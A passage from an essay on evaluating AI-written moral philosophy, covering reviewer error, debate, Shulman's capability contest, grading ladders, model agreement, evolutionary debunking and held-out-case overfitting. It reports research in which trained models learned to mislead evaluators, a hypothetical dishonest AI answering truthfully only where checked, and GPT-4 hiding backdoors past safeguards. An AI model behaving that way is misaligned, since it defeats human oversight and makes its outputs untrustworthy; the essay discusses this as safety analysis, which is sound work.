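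Both are probably right, since reviewers, like proof checkers, can often establish what follows from a theory's principles but not whether the principles are true. Even a correct text may not be worth reading. Kenny Easwaran recounted a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading.

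### Judging philosophy and writing it

Optimists about AI philosophy can accept all this and still expect reviewers to be useful. Many people who could never have written *A Theory of Justice* can tell that it is better than a student essay. If people can recognize better philosophy than they can write, their approval could guide an AI system to write better philosophy than they could. Bentham's Bulldog's grading scheme relies on this assumption, and Snoswell and colleagues also appeal to the principle that verifying an answer is easier than generating one.

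The principle holds most clearly for problems like sudoku, where a puzzle may take an hour to solve but a completed grid takes a minute to check, because the grid contains everything the checker needs. A reviewer of a moral theory needs more than the text, because the theory's worst flaw might be a case that the author never mentions. Thinking of that case unaided can take as much creativity as writing the theory.

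Pessimists can add that recognizing quality in ordinary texts is a different skill from recognizing it in texts selected to exploit the reader. Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged 31% of the model's programs before training and 46% after. A developer who relied on the first figure would have underestimated how often the evaluators misjudged the trained model's programs.

Much depends on whether a generator can more easily find a good theory or a bad one that reviewers overrate. A more capable generator might find it easiest to persuade people by being right. This seems plausible when reviewers can readily catch mistakes, such as a contradiction between two stated principles, but less plausible when they can hardly assess a claim, such as one about how much weight to give the interests of people who may never exist.

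### Time, opponents and anonymous review

Training on unhurried ratings didn't prevent the problem in Wen and colleagues' reading task. The first reading reward came from people who judged arguments without a time limit, yet the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 points. The reward model may have imitated these judges imperfectly, and the final evaluators had only three minutes. More time would have helped them, since the official answers came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit.

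Changing the reviewers may not be enough either. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled even though their ratings had not been used to train the models. New reviewers help if their weaknesses differ from the old reviewers', which is more likely if they belong to a rival school of moral philosophy than if they trained in the same department.

Another option is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Akbir Khan and colleagues stated their finding in the title of a 2024 paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Wen and colleagues list debate and machine-written critiques among possible aids for evaluators, but caution that most such research hasn't tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors.

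In a debate, an opponent points out flaws, so the reviewer only has to confirm them. If a theory of population ethics uses "worth living" in two senses, a reviewer might miss the change, but it is easy to see once an opponent quotes the two sentences side by side. Debate helps less when the two sides disagree about whether an intuition is reliable, because the reviewer has no passage to check. And if developers train the debaters to win, the reviewer's decision becomes another proxy, since a debater could win by making a sound theory look confused.

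In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviews of the agents' final papers contained many of the same objections that human experts raised, including the most damaging ones. But the reviews listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the criticisms similar weight. A reviewer who received forty criticisms of a moral theory would need to know which ones mattered, and that requires much of the judgment the criticisms were supposed to replace.

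Hiding the author's identity solves a different problem by removing prejudice against machines, along with any deference to famous philosophers. In Meincke and colleagues' main study, 642 people chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 46.8% of the time when labels identified the source, and 53.7% of the time without labels. The advice was the same, so the labels alone lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points. Before seeing any advice, only 27.4% said they would prefer advice from an AI, but that question was worded differently.

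Concealing who or what wrote a theory removes the evidence that Schwitzgebel wants readers to have, and it doesn't stop a persuasive style from swaying reviewers. Worse, it can hide how many candidates the theory had to beat, which reviewers need to know because of the optimizer's curse. Journals or governments could conceal the authorship and still tell reviewers how many other theories the developer discarded.

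## Proposals to test the AI philosopher instead of the theory

A reviewer who can't tell whether a moral theory is true might still be able to find out whether its author reasons well, just as a patient who can't evaluate a diagnosis can ask how often the doctor has been right before. Several proposals apply this idea to AI systems that generate moral theories. People would test a system's skill, or test it on other work, and trust its moral theories more if it did well.

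Bentham's Bulldog discusses three such proposals in an essay on AI philosophy for the research group Forethought. The blogger estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This estimate is a personal judgment, not a calculation, and the blogger doesn't predict when it might happen. The blogger also thinks that even AIs that fell short of this would probably get closer to the answers than humans.

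### A contest on questions with known answers

Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman most promising. Developers would build several very capable AIs and give each a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for reasoning. One constitution might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The AIs would compete on questions whose answers people can check, in areas such as mathematics, physics and forecasting. People would then put moral questions to the winner, or to a mix of the best few, and trust the answers.

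Shulman explained the idea in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. He mentioned mundane rules, such as asking whether you would reach the same verdict if the political sides were swapped, or stating a hypothesis before looking at the data. The second rule has a good record. Shulman estimates that about half of the results in prestigious scientific journals hold up when someone repeats the study. When journals commit to publishing a study based on its plan alone, the results hold up about as often as their statistics imply. But he adds that some researchers might invent their data if every journal worked this way.

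Nobody scores the moral theory in the contest, so a generator gains nothing by adding exceptions to it or polishing the theory's style. The rules of reasoning can still overfit. Shulman wants a small and simple set that "can't be gerrymandered", because a long enough rulebook could list the answer to every test question.

The number of independent questions also matters. One hard test would be to predict quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900. Shulman points out that an AI trained on the right answer to that question has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible, so the two questions are not independent tests. If 1,000 constitutions each produced random answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions, about one would get a perfect score.

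A larger problem is that skill on checkable questions may not carry over to ethics. Suppose both skills follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. The winner of a contest among 1,000 AIs would be about 3.24 standard deviations above average on checkable questions, but only about 3.24r above average in moral philosophy. That would make it a better moral philosopher than about 95% of the field if r is 0.5, but only about 63% if r is 0.1.

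Measuring r directly would require reliable scores for moral philosophy, which would make the contest unnecessary. Developers could at least check whether the constitutions that win in mathematics also win in forecasting, biology and history. If the ranking changed between fields, they would have little reason to expect it to hold in ethics. A stable ranking would be encouraging, though ethics could still be an exception.

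Some rules might even help in science but do harm in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that success in checkable areas may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. The contest would then favour AIs with a strong preference for simplicity, and the winner would apply that preference to morality. If Ross was right that there are seven basic duties, doing so would be a mistake, and no result in physics could reveal it.

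In the comments on Forethought's site, a reader argued that people should adjust for such differences by careful reasoning, instead of just extrapolating from checkable questions. One reply suggested also testing the AIs on uncheckable questions where people are confident of the answer. That would catch an AI that saw nothing wrong with torture, but it would make agreement with human intuitions part of the score again. The reader also wanted to ask whether the AIs' rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. This is sensible, though people would have to judge this by their own philosophical standards.

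### The escalating ladder

In the second plan, philosophers grade the first AIs, and each improved generation grades the next. Bentham's Bulldog calls this the "escalating ladder" and wants the graders to reward skill in reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The blogger thinks current models do better philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students, so human philosophers should be able to grade the first few generations.

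Grading for skill removes the incentive to flatter the judges' moral views, but it also removes information about which view is right. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. The ladder could then produce increasingly skilful defenders of both. The blogger thinks this is far from certain, because someone competent enough in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and someone competent enough in philosophy may similarly be able to see which moral view is right. But biologists could compare that theory with fossils and living species, whereas the graders would have only arguments and intuitions.

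Graders can't ignore conclusions entirely either. As Bentham's Bulldog says, a sufficiently wrong answer is evidence that the reasoning went wrong somewhere. Philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion and those who find it absurd will therefore suspect each other's arguments. So graders will still reward agreement to some extent, even if they all try to be neutral.

Each generation in the ladder can also add its judges' errors. Suppose each generation's standard of good philosophy correlates at 0.9 with that of the judges who graded it, and the new errors are independent of the earlier ones. After ten generations, the correlation with the original human standard is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

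A low correlation would be welcome if the AIs had been correcting human mistakes, which is the purpose of the ladder. But human philosophers would see much the same growing disagreement with their own judgments whether the AIs were correcting mistakes or introducing them. They could still check the later AIs' work for elementary errors, such as contradictions, but not for a gradual shift in how much weight the AIs gave to different considerations.

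The errors may also all go in one direction. If human graders slightly overrate ingenious arguments, the first AIs will be unusually ingenious and may give ingenuity even more weight when they grade their successors. Training for approval has already taught a reading-comprehension model to defend wrong answers more persuasively, and the ladder would repeat such training at every rung.

These proposals depend on the premise that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce, which one commenter at Forethought found "not at all obvious". Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this advantage might run out at some level of competence, but would be surprised if it stopped abruptly. Even a gradual decline would cause trouble, because the grades would become less reliable without looking any different.

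### Agreement between models

As a third check, developers could train several lines of AIs separately and trust the answers they agree on. Bentham's Bulldog would also compare the results of different plans, and give more weight to an answer reached by both the contest and the ladder than to one reached by only one of them. Shulman hopes for something similar in politics. If AIs built by people with opposing views give the same answer, and it isn't the one their builders expected, a bystander has good reason to believe it.

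Agreement among AI judges is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each judge misses a given flaw in a moral theory 20% of the time.

| How the judges' errors are related | Flaws that two judges both miss | Flaws that twelve judges all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | Almost none |
| Identical for half of the flaws, independent for the other half | 12% | 10% |
| Always identical | 20% | 20% |

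In the middle row, ten extra judges reduce the missed flaws by only two percentage points. All the judges miss the remaining 10% for the same reason, so more judges of the same kind would not reveal them. If developers trained a generator to satisfy all twelve judges, the training would select for theories with exactly those flaws.

Models that learn from much the same text could easily share mistakes. In response to the worry that an AI without feelings might not understand why pain is bad, Bentham's Bulldog says that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions. That is plausible, but it relies on the models sharing a source, so if ten of them agree about a moral question, they may all be reproducing the same human opinion.

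Bentham's Bulldog also expects a superintelligent AI to lack some standard human biases, such as the neglect of scale that comes from being unable to picture large numbers. If so, agreement between AIs could be stronger evidence than agreement between people. But philosophers often dispute which moral intuitions are biases, so an AI that felt no discomfort at the repugnant conclusion might lack either a bias or an insight.

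Comparing models can expose errors even when their agreement proves little. If two models contradict each other on a question with a single answer, at least one of them is wrong. Developers would lose this benefit if they retrained the models until they all gave the same answer.

### Intuitions shaped by natural selection

In the contest and the ladder, developers select AIs for one thing and hope they turn out to be good at another. Human moral intuitions may have a similar history, if natural selection shaped them without regard to moral truth. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, such as Street's, we would then not be justified in relying on those intuitions.

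Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain debunking arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it, the belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In a debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill.

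Street compares relying on such values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. Street argues that we can't count on reflection to correct our values, because we can only assess some value judgments by using others. If most of the original judgments are mistaken, the ones we use to correct them are probably mistaken too. The same would apply to an AI that began with human intuitions, even if it reflected on them much faster than we can.

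Street's explanation is simpler than the realist claim that selection favoured a grasp of moral truth. She thinks a moral judgment works a bit like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who felt that they should return favours did so and gained from the cooperation, whether or not the feeling was correct. This account doesn't need independent moral truths, and it also explains why people tend to favour their own group, which many of us now think is wrong.

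Bentham's Bulldog draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Natural selection never favored creatures for solving philosophical puzzles, yet it produced some who, in the blogger's view, know that the external world is real and that average utilitarianism is false. They can find such truths because they evolved a general ability to reason. Developers would select for philosophical competence more directly than evolution did, so they should be able to do better.

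Street had considered the idea that our ability to grasp moral truth is a by-product of selection for other abilities. Our ability to do astrophysics is a by-product, but it extends simpler abilities to perceive and model our surroundings, which selection favored because they were accurate. A realist would have to name a simpler ability that is related to moral truth in the same way. Street thinks that if selection never favored accuracy about morality, it would be an incredible coincidence for such a specialized ability to appear as a side effect, just as it would be for the human eye to emerge from selection for something unrelated to sight.

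The by-product idea is more convincing for some parts of moral philosophy than for others. Noticing a contradiction takes similar skill in ethics and physics, and an AI could learn it from questions with known answers. Judging how much a broken promise matters seems different, because success in physics doesn't test that judgment. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the intuitions that make an AI superintelligent in other fields might also work in philosophy, but could "see things going either way".

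Bentham's Bulldog also gives examples of knowledge that nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after they move beyond the edge of the visible universe. A reader of Forethought replied that we believe this because it follows from a precise theory that physicists built from a great deal of evidence. The reader thinks ethics likewise advances through contact with the world. On that view, an AI philosopher would make little progress by thought alone and would need to learn from how people's lives go.

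Many debunking arguments have narrower targets, which according to Dale and Saad include retribution, egoism and the preference for our own species. These arguments can correct prejudices, but Dale and Saad note that sophisticated agents can easily produce new debunking arguments. A generator could offer an evolutionary explanation for each intuition that counts against its theory but not for those that support it. To prevent this, reviewers could require the generator to apply every debunking argument to both groups of intuitions.

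Debunking arguments can also make test results outdated. An AI that doesn't encounter them during testing could change its values when it reads about them later. Training it on a few examples may not prevent this. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject bias against other species because the bias comes from tribal loyalty, and then stops caring about friends and family for the same reason. Any grades philosophers had given its moral judgment would then be based on values it no longer held.

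Dale and Saad emphasize that these arguments are extremely controversial, and that they could change an AI's values even if they are unsound. Street concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes, which would explain why our judgments often match them. In that case, an AI would need to start from the right people's attitudes and reflect on them in the right way, and a contest in physics and mathematics would not test whether it did.

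### Whether philosophy has a method to learn

Wei Dai, a self-taught writer on AI and philosophy, doubts that the methods that make AIs good at science will make them good at philosophy. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024) compares the problem to image generators that drew beautiful landscapes but gave people six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, as good philosophy is. But developers could take more photographs of hands, they understood how hands work, and anyone could see whether a drawing had improved. Dai thinks philosophy has none of these advantages.

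Dai later added that image generators had become much better at hands, as one would expect from the comparison, since anyone can check a hand by counting its fingers.

A commenter objected that AIs could learn philosophy from the existing literature and human ratings, and that people would notice a philosophically incompetent AI and refuse to give it power. Dai answered that developers will optimize AIs for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive arguments. The commenter's point holds for an obviously confused AI, but it is much less reassuring about one that has learned from human ratings how to sound like a good philosopher.

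*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents the opposite case. It starts from Williamson's view that philosophy is a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from one another. On this view, philosophy's methods overlap with those of other sciences, and it advances through small contributions by thousands of people, some great and some mediocre. If so, AIs that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post nonetheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

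One reply to the post challenges Williamson's view by arguing that people understand the methods of mathematics and science better than those of philosophy. Mathematics has formal logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction rule that considers every computer program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Both are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. Similarly, AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* identifies the lack of a working definition of good philosophy as the main obstacle to automating it.

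According to *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), Williamson recommends that philosophers value precision over profundity, build formal models that make testable predictions where they can, and accept constraints from other disciplines. An AI could learn to follow this advice, and people could check whether it had. But a moral theory's predictions are verdicts about cases, which people can only test against intuitions.

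Even if Williamson is right, his view doesn't justify Shulman's contest. Sciences differ enough that an excellent chemist may be a poor mathematician. If philosophy is as far from chemistry as mathematics is, a good record in chemistry is only modest evidence of philosophical skill. Williamson's view better supports the hope that developers could train an AI to do philosophy than the hope that they could identify a good AI philosopher without testing its philosophy.

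### Ability and disposition

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it will be easier to make an AI able to do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection than to make it disposed to do so when it matters. In Carlsmith's view, a sufficiently advanced AI will be better than people at nearly everything, including this kind of philosophy. Carlsmith calls it "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend human moral concepts to new cases, and people may still care a great deal about having it done their way.

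His main example is manipulation. An AI that can predict exactly how people will react to every sentence needs a very good understanding of the difference between persuading and manipulating them. It can't always ask them where that difference lies, because it may know that their answer will depend on how it words the question, and then choosing the wording already raises the issue of whether it is manipulating them.

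Tests of skill are poorly suited to this problem, because an AI that is able but not disposed to reason well could do so in an exam and reason differently afterwards. Shulman's contest has the same weakness. A dishonest AI could answer truthfully wherever people can check its answers, but slant its answers to moral questions. This would be an adversarial Goodhart effect, because the AI's accurate record wouldn't predict its behaviour on the questions people most want to ask.

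Shulman proposes a stress test in which developers train an AI to deceive people while obeying all the rules of good reasoning, and keep strengthening the rules until the deception fails. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in its solutions to programming problems. The researchers' safeguards caught some but not all of them. The stress test is much better than asking an AI to be honest. However, developers have to know when they have been deceived, which is easier with programs and historical facts than with theories of justice.

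Carlsmith suggests several other approaches, such as training on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning and using AI to help people grade work they couldn't have produced. He would also let AIs reflect on their values in a contained setting, to see where they end up, and use tools that examine a model's internal workings. The last two don't depend on how persuasive the AI's finished argument is, so they are harder to satisfy with good style alone. But developers would still have to decide whether the reasoning they observed was good.

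In a reply to Carlsmith, Dai argued that human evaluations don't seem safe when an AI optimizes against them with superhuman power, and that methods for helping people supervise stronger AIs have been underwhelming so far. An AI might also look philosophically competent without having learned everything that matters. Dai added that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much philosophers disagree, so an AI that copied it faithfully would also copy its mistakes.

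Carlsmith and Dai disagree less than it first appears. Carlsmith expects AIs to develop philosophical ability eventually, but accepts that timing matters because people may rely on AIs' philosophical judgment before it is good enough. Dai worries mainly about that period. In the meantime, a bad result on a test of skill would be a good reason not to rely on an AI's moral theories, whether Carlsmith or Dai is right. A good result would be harder to interpret, since the AI might have learned what its graders like, or might reason well only when someone is checking.

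## Hidden and new cases as tests

An AI system that has learned what its graders like may still do badly on questions it has never seen. Developers can therefore withhold some moral cases from a theory generator until it has produced a theory, then compare the theory's verdicts with people's intuitions about those cases. Machine-learning researchers routinely test models on such *held-out cases*.

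The method works well against lucky fits, such as the roughly 100 two-clause theories that matched at least 18 of 20 coin tosses in an earlier example. If the evaluators toss 20 more coins, each of those theories has a 0.02% chance of matching at least 18 again, so the chance that any of them does is about 2%.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science say that a theory *accommodates* evidence if its author designed it to fit that evidence, and *predicts* the evidence if it fits without having been designed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both predict heads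 on the last toss, but the second person is much more credible. Guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is extremely unlikely, so that person probably has a reliable method.

On this account, a successful prediction matters because it is evidence of how someone arrived at the theory. Marc Lange pointed out that the difference between the two people almost disappears if the tosses alternate between tails and heads, because anyone can see that pattern.

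In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) explain the advantage of prediction in terms of overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie builds her theory to fit all of it, while Penny builds hers on the first part and correctly predicts the rest. Annie may have fitted the errors in the data as well as the pattern. Penny can't have fitted the errors in data she didn't use, and her success suggests that she didn't overfit the first part either.

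If we can check for overfitting directly, though, it doesn't matter who predicted what. For some equations, scientists can do this with a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. They take the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the equation assigns to the data, and subtract the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose an equation with two parameters has a logarithm of −14, and one with ten parameters has a logarithm of −9. Their scores are −16 and −19, so we should expect the simpler equation to predict better, even if its author had seen all the data. Prediction also adds nothing if Penny and Annie propose the same theory.

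Some accommodated claims are reliable even though they were built to fit known data. In an example from Deborah Mayo, someone reports the average of a class's test scores. That claim could hardly fit the scores and be false.

No one can calculate Akaike's score for a typical moral theory, since much of its flexibility may lie in its vocabulary. Success on held-out cases is therefore valuable evidence that a generator hasn't overfitted. The cases can be old ones. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but the oddity still counts as a prediction of his theory if he didn't use it to build the theory.

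### How a held-out set wears out

Held-out cases give an unbiased score the first time developers use them. After that, developers learn something about the answers from each reported score. Suppose they can see 100 yes-or-no cases but not the answer key. They submit a list of verdicts, learn the score, reverse one verdict and submit again. If the score rises, the new verdict matches the key; otherwise the old one did. After about 100 submissions they know the whole key, and can add exceptions to any theory until it gets full marks.

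A cruder method also works. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone could climb the rankings of a machine-learning competition without learning anything about the subject:

1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each of these lists agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 100 held-out cases, the vote would get about 71 right after 100 random lists and about 86 after 400, but on any other case it would do no better than chance.

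Developers can overfit to held-out cases without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, with 10,000 measurements of each example. The labels were random, so no method could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new examples. As a seemingly sensible precaution, the analyst chose 500 measurements that seemed related to the labels in both sets, then combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples because the analyst had already used those examples to choose the measurements.

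A theory generator trained on its score on held-out cases would receive far more feedback than this analyst. Those cases would then be training data, even if the generator never saw their text.

### Two ways to reveal less

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout to make held-out data last longer. Applied to moral theories, it would work like this:

1. The evaluators' program calculates how often a theory matches intuitions about the visible cases and about the held-out cases.
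2. If the two scores are close, the program reports only the visible score, which the developers already know.
3. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the program reports the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one point from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so that developers can't work out its exact value. With a threshold of about four percentage points, the program would report 90% for a theory that matches 90% of visible cases and 88% of held-out ones. If the theory matched 95% of visible cases and 80% of held-out ones, the program would report a figure near 80% and use up a point. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout correctly showed that the classifier was no better than chance.

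The mathematical guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose evaluators want 95% confidence that 1,000 answers will all be within ten percentage points of the truth, as long as the generator overfits fewer than ten times. They would need about 17 million held-out cases by the theorem's formula. Dwork and colleagues don't intend people to apply these settings directly, and their simulation worked with far fewer examples. But a few hundred moral cases would be far too few for the guarantee to apply.

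Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and then rounds the score to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of five percentage points, five submissions might receive these replies:

| Submission | Actual held-out score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 72% | 70% |
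| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 4 | 74% | 75% |
| 5 | 81% | 80% |

Developers can't exploit the difference between 70% and 72% because the Ladder doesn't reveal it. The Ladder can publish only about 20 improvements between 0% and 100%, however many theories developers submit. If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows about tenfold, while the limit on the Ladder's error grows by about a quarter. Blum and Hardt also recalculated the ranking of a real contest with 1,785 usable submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, and the ranking hardly changed.

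The Ladder is weaker if one developer uses several accounts, since each account receives its own replies. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the required number of held-out cases grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that ran 50 copies of a theory generator and pooled their scores would have the same advantage, so evaluators should treat all the copies as one participant.

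### Less overfitting than expected

Repeated testing did surprisingly little harm to image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had been a standard test for almost a decade when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new photographs, collected by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

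The ranking of the models barely changed, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drop. If developers had merely been fitting the old photographs, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after more years of tuning. Instead, each extra percentage point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced much of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of old and new photographs. Correcting for that bias left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

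*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants there see their scores on one part of the test data, and the organizers use another part for the final ranking. Most of the classification contests showed little or no overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the possible effect was usually below one percentage point.

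Blum and Hardt suggest this is because many contestants only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best and ignore small differences, so they behave as if they were using the Ladder. Automated training on the scores would respond to small differences too.

The exceptions in the Kaggle study are the most relevant to ethics. In one contest, contestants could see their scores on only 90 of the test examples. Another contest had about 4,000 examples in total, all brain recordings from just seven people. A set of 4,000 moral cases written by seven philosophers might likewise provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent cases would.

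### Cases that models have already seen

The contestants in these studies had not read the answers beforehand, but a language model's training text can include a test's questions, its answers and years of discussion about them. Researchers call this *contamination*. A model can also look up the answers during the test, as coding agents sometimes appear to do.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, treats contamination as one of its main concerns. It distinguishes moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors want evaluators to include adversarial tests designed to expose a model that only appears competent.

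A model has probably encountered *Trolley* and *Bridge* many times, along with the usual verdicts, so Haas and colleagues recommend unfamiliar cases, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. UAB Reporter (2026), published by co-author Joshua May's university, exaggerates when it says that today's models have "essentially memorized the entire internet".

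Researchers also recommend changing the details of each case. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should take the first kind of detail into account and ignore the second. The answer format matters too, since researchers have found that models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short written reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

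Evaluators could produce thousands of cases this way and keep most of them secret. They should be careful how they count them, though, because a template with three relevant details and four irrelevant ones, each with two possible values, produces 128 cases but only eight morally different situations.

Changing irrelevant details is especially useful because evaluators can detect an inconsistency without knowing which verdict is right. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can learn to ignore irrelevant details without learning how much the relevant ones matter.

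Evaluators also have to decide which details are relevant, and moral theories disagree about this. Everyone accepts that the day of the week makes no difference to whether a lie is wrong. But a utilitarian may think that physically pushing someone is no worse than throwing a switch with the same result, while a critic thinks it is worse. If evaluators build either answer into the test, they favour one side's theory before the generator has written anything.

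### Which moral cases to hold back

Powers doubts that ethicists can simply borrow this remedy for overfitting from scientists. It isn't clear how to choose the cases, or whether there are enough good ones to set some aside.

Choosing held-out cases at random works best when there are many independent cases. Trolley cases often come in families that differ by one detail, so a random choice might put *Tractor Case* in the visible set and *Tractor Case II* in the held-out set. A generator could then do well on the held-out cases without applying its theory to anything very new. In GenEth's evaluation, most of the test questions were themselves training cases.

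Evaluators could instead hold back a whole subject, such as medical consent, and see whether a theory developed from cases about promises and rescues still works. This is a harder test, but a failure could mean either that the theory is wrong or that medicine involves considerations that never arise in the other cases. Testing on several subjects would help if there were enough cases in each.

Small sets also give imprecise results. A theory that matches 80% of intuitions in general would match at least 18 of 20 held-out ones about a fifth of the time. A theory that matches 90% would fall short of 18 about a third of the time, so evaluators could prefer the worse theory.

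Powers's doubt about the number of cases seems less serious if ordinary people can judge new cases and AI systems can help write them. Cases are easy to produce, and a few hundred would make the results much more precise, but it is harder to know whether the judgments are right.

### Biases in the answer key

Held-out intuitions usually come from the same kind of people as the visible ones, so they contain the same systematic errors. The table compares three theories on large sets of visible and held-out cases. It uses the earlier example, which stipulates a moral truth and includes 10% random mistakes and a bias about physical contact.

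| Theory | Visible intuitions matched | Held-out intuitions matched | New cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased theory with an exception for every misfit | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Biased theory without the exceptions | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| True theory | 74% | 74% | 100% |

The exceptions fail on the held-out cases because they were fitted to random mistakes that don't recur. But the biased theory still beats the true one on these cases, and adding more of them would only make evaluators more certain of the wrong result.

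The Kantian principle with a special clause for husbands might have passed a test on hidden cases. Suppose Kant had asked his neighbours about 100 marriages, built the theory on 50 of their verdicts and tested it on the other 50. Most of his neighbours took the husband's authority for granted, so the clause would have improved the theory's score on both halves. Their views about women's incomes and public roles would probably have supported the clause too.

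To find a bias like this, evaluators need judgments from people who are unlikely to share it. Wives would have been a good choice in Kant's case. But people in a disadvantaged group can accept the prevailing view too, and evaluators can't deliberately correct for a bias that nobody has thought of.

### Sealed judgments and opponents' cases

Evaluators can at least prevent a theory from influencing the judgments that test it. People who admire a theory may judge borderline cases in its favour, and a persuasive AI system could strengthen this bias. Evaluators should record the judgments before anyone sees the theory and keep them sealed until the theory is finished.

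*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) supports this precaution. It argues that when scientists build a theory to fit existing data, we can be more confident that they didn't fabricate or alter the data to suit the theory. Dellsén thinks this advantage can coexist with those of prediction. Sealed judgments offer both kinds of protection, because no one can alter them to suit the theory and the generator can't use them to build it.

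The drawback is that people can't revise sealed judgments in response to good arguments. They might learn from a theory that they had overlooked someone's interests, and rightly change their minds. Evaluators could ask the same people again after they have read the theory and criticisms of it, and report both sets of answers. They would need to investigate any large shift, since either insight or clever rhetoric could have caused it.

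Opponents of a theory can also write useful test cases. A Kantian who wants to refute a utilitarian theory will look for situations its developers would rather avoid, and these will probably expose more weaknesses than a random sample would. The developers also can't quietly leave out awkward cases such as *Bridge*.

Opponents' cases are not a fair sample, and their number can be misleading. If a theory is true, every intuition that conflicts with it is mistaken. Suppose people have intuitions about 1,000 cases and 10% are wrong. An opponent who searched them all would find 100 counterexamples to the true theory, all based on mistaken intuitions. A long list of counterexamples from a diligent opponent is therefore not enough reason to reject a theory.

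Evaluators should search equally hard for counterexamples to each rival theory and ask why intuitions conflict with each. They could also count only cases whose verdicts both camps had agreed on in advance. That would make the answer key more trustworthy but, like the Andersons' restriction to settled questions, would leave out the disputed cases.

### Later moral opinion

Some biases fade over time, so later generations may be able to spot errors that everyone now shares. *ProgressGym* (2024) uses historical texts to study moral change. Developers could give a generator only such texts from before 1800 and compare its theory with later opinion. If the theory implied that slavery and the subordination of wives were wrong, even though most of the sources defended them, the generator would have done more than copy the prejudices of that time.

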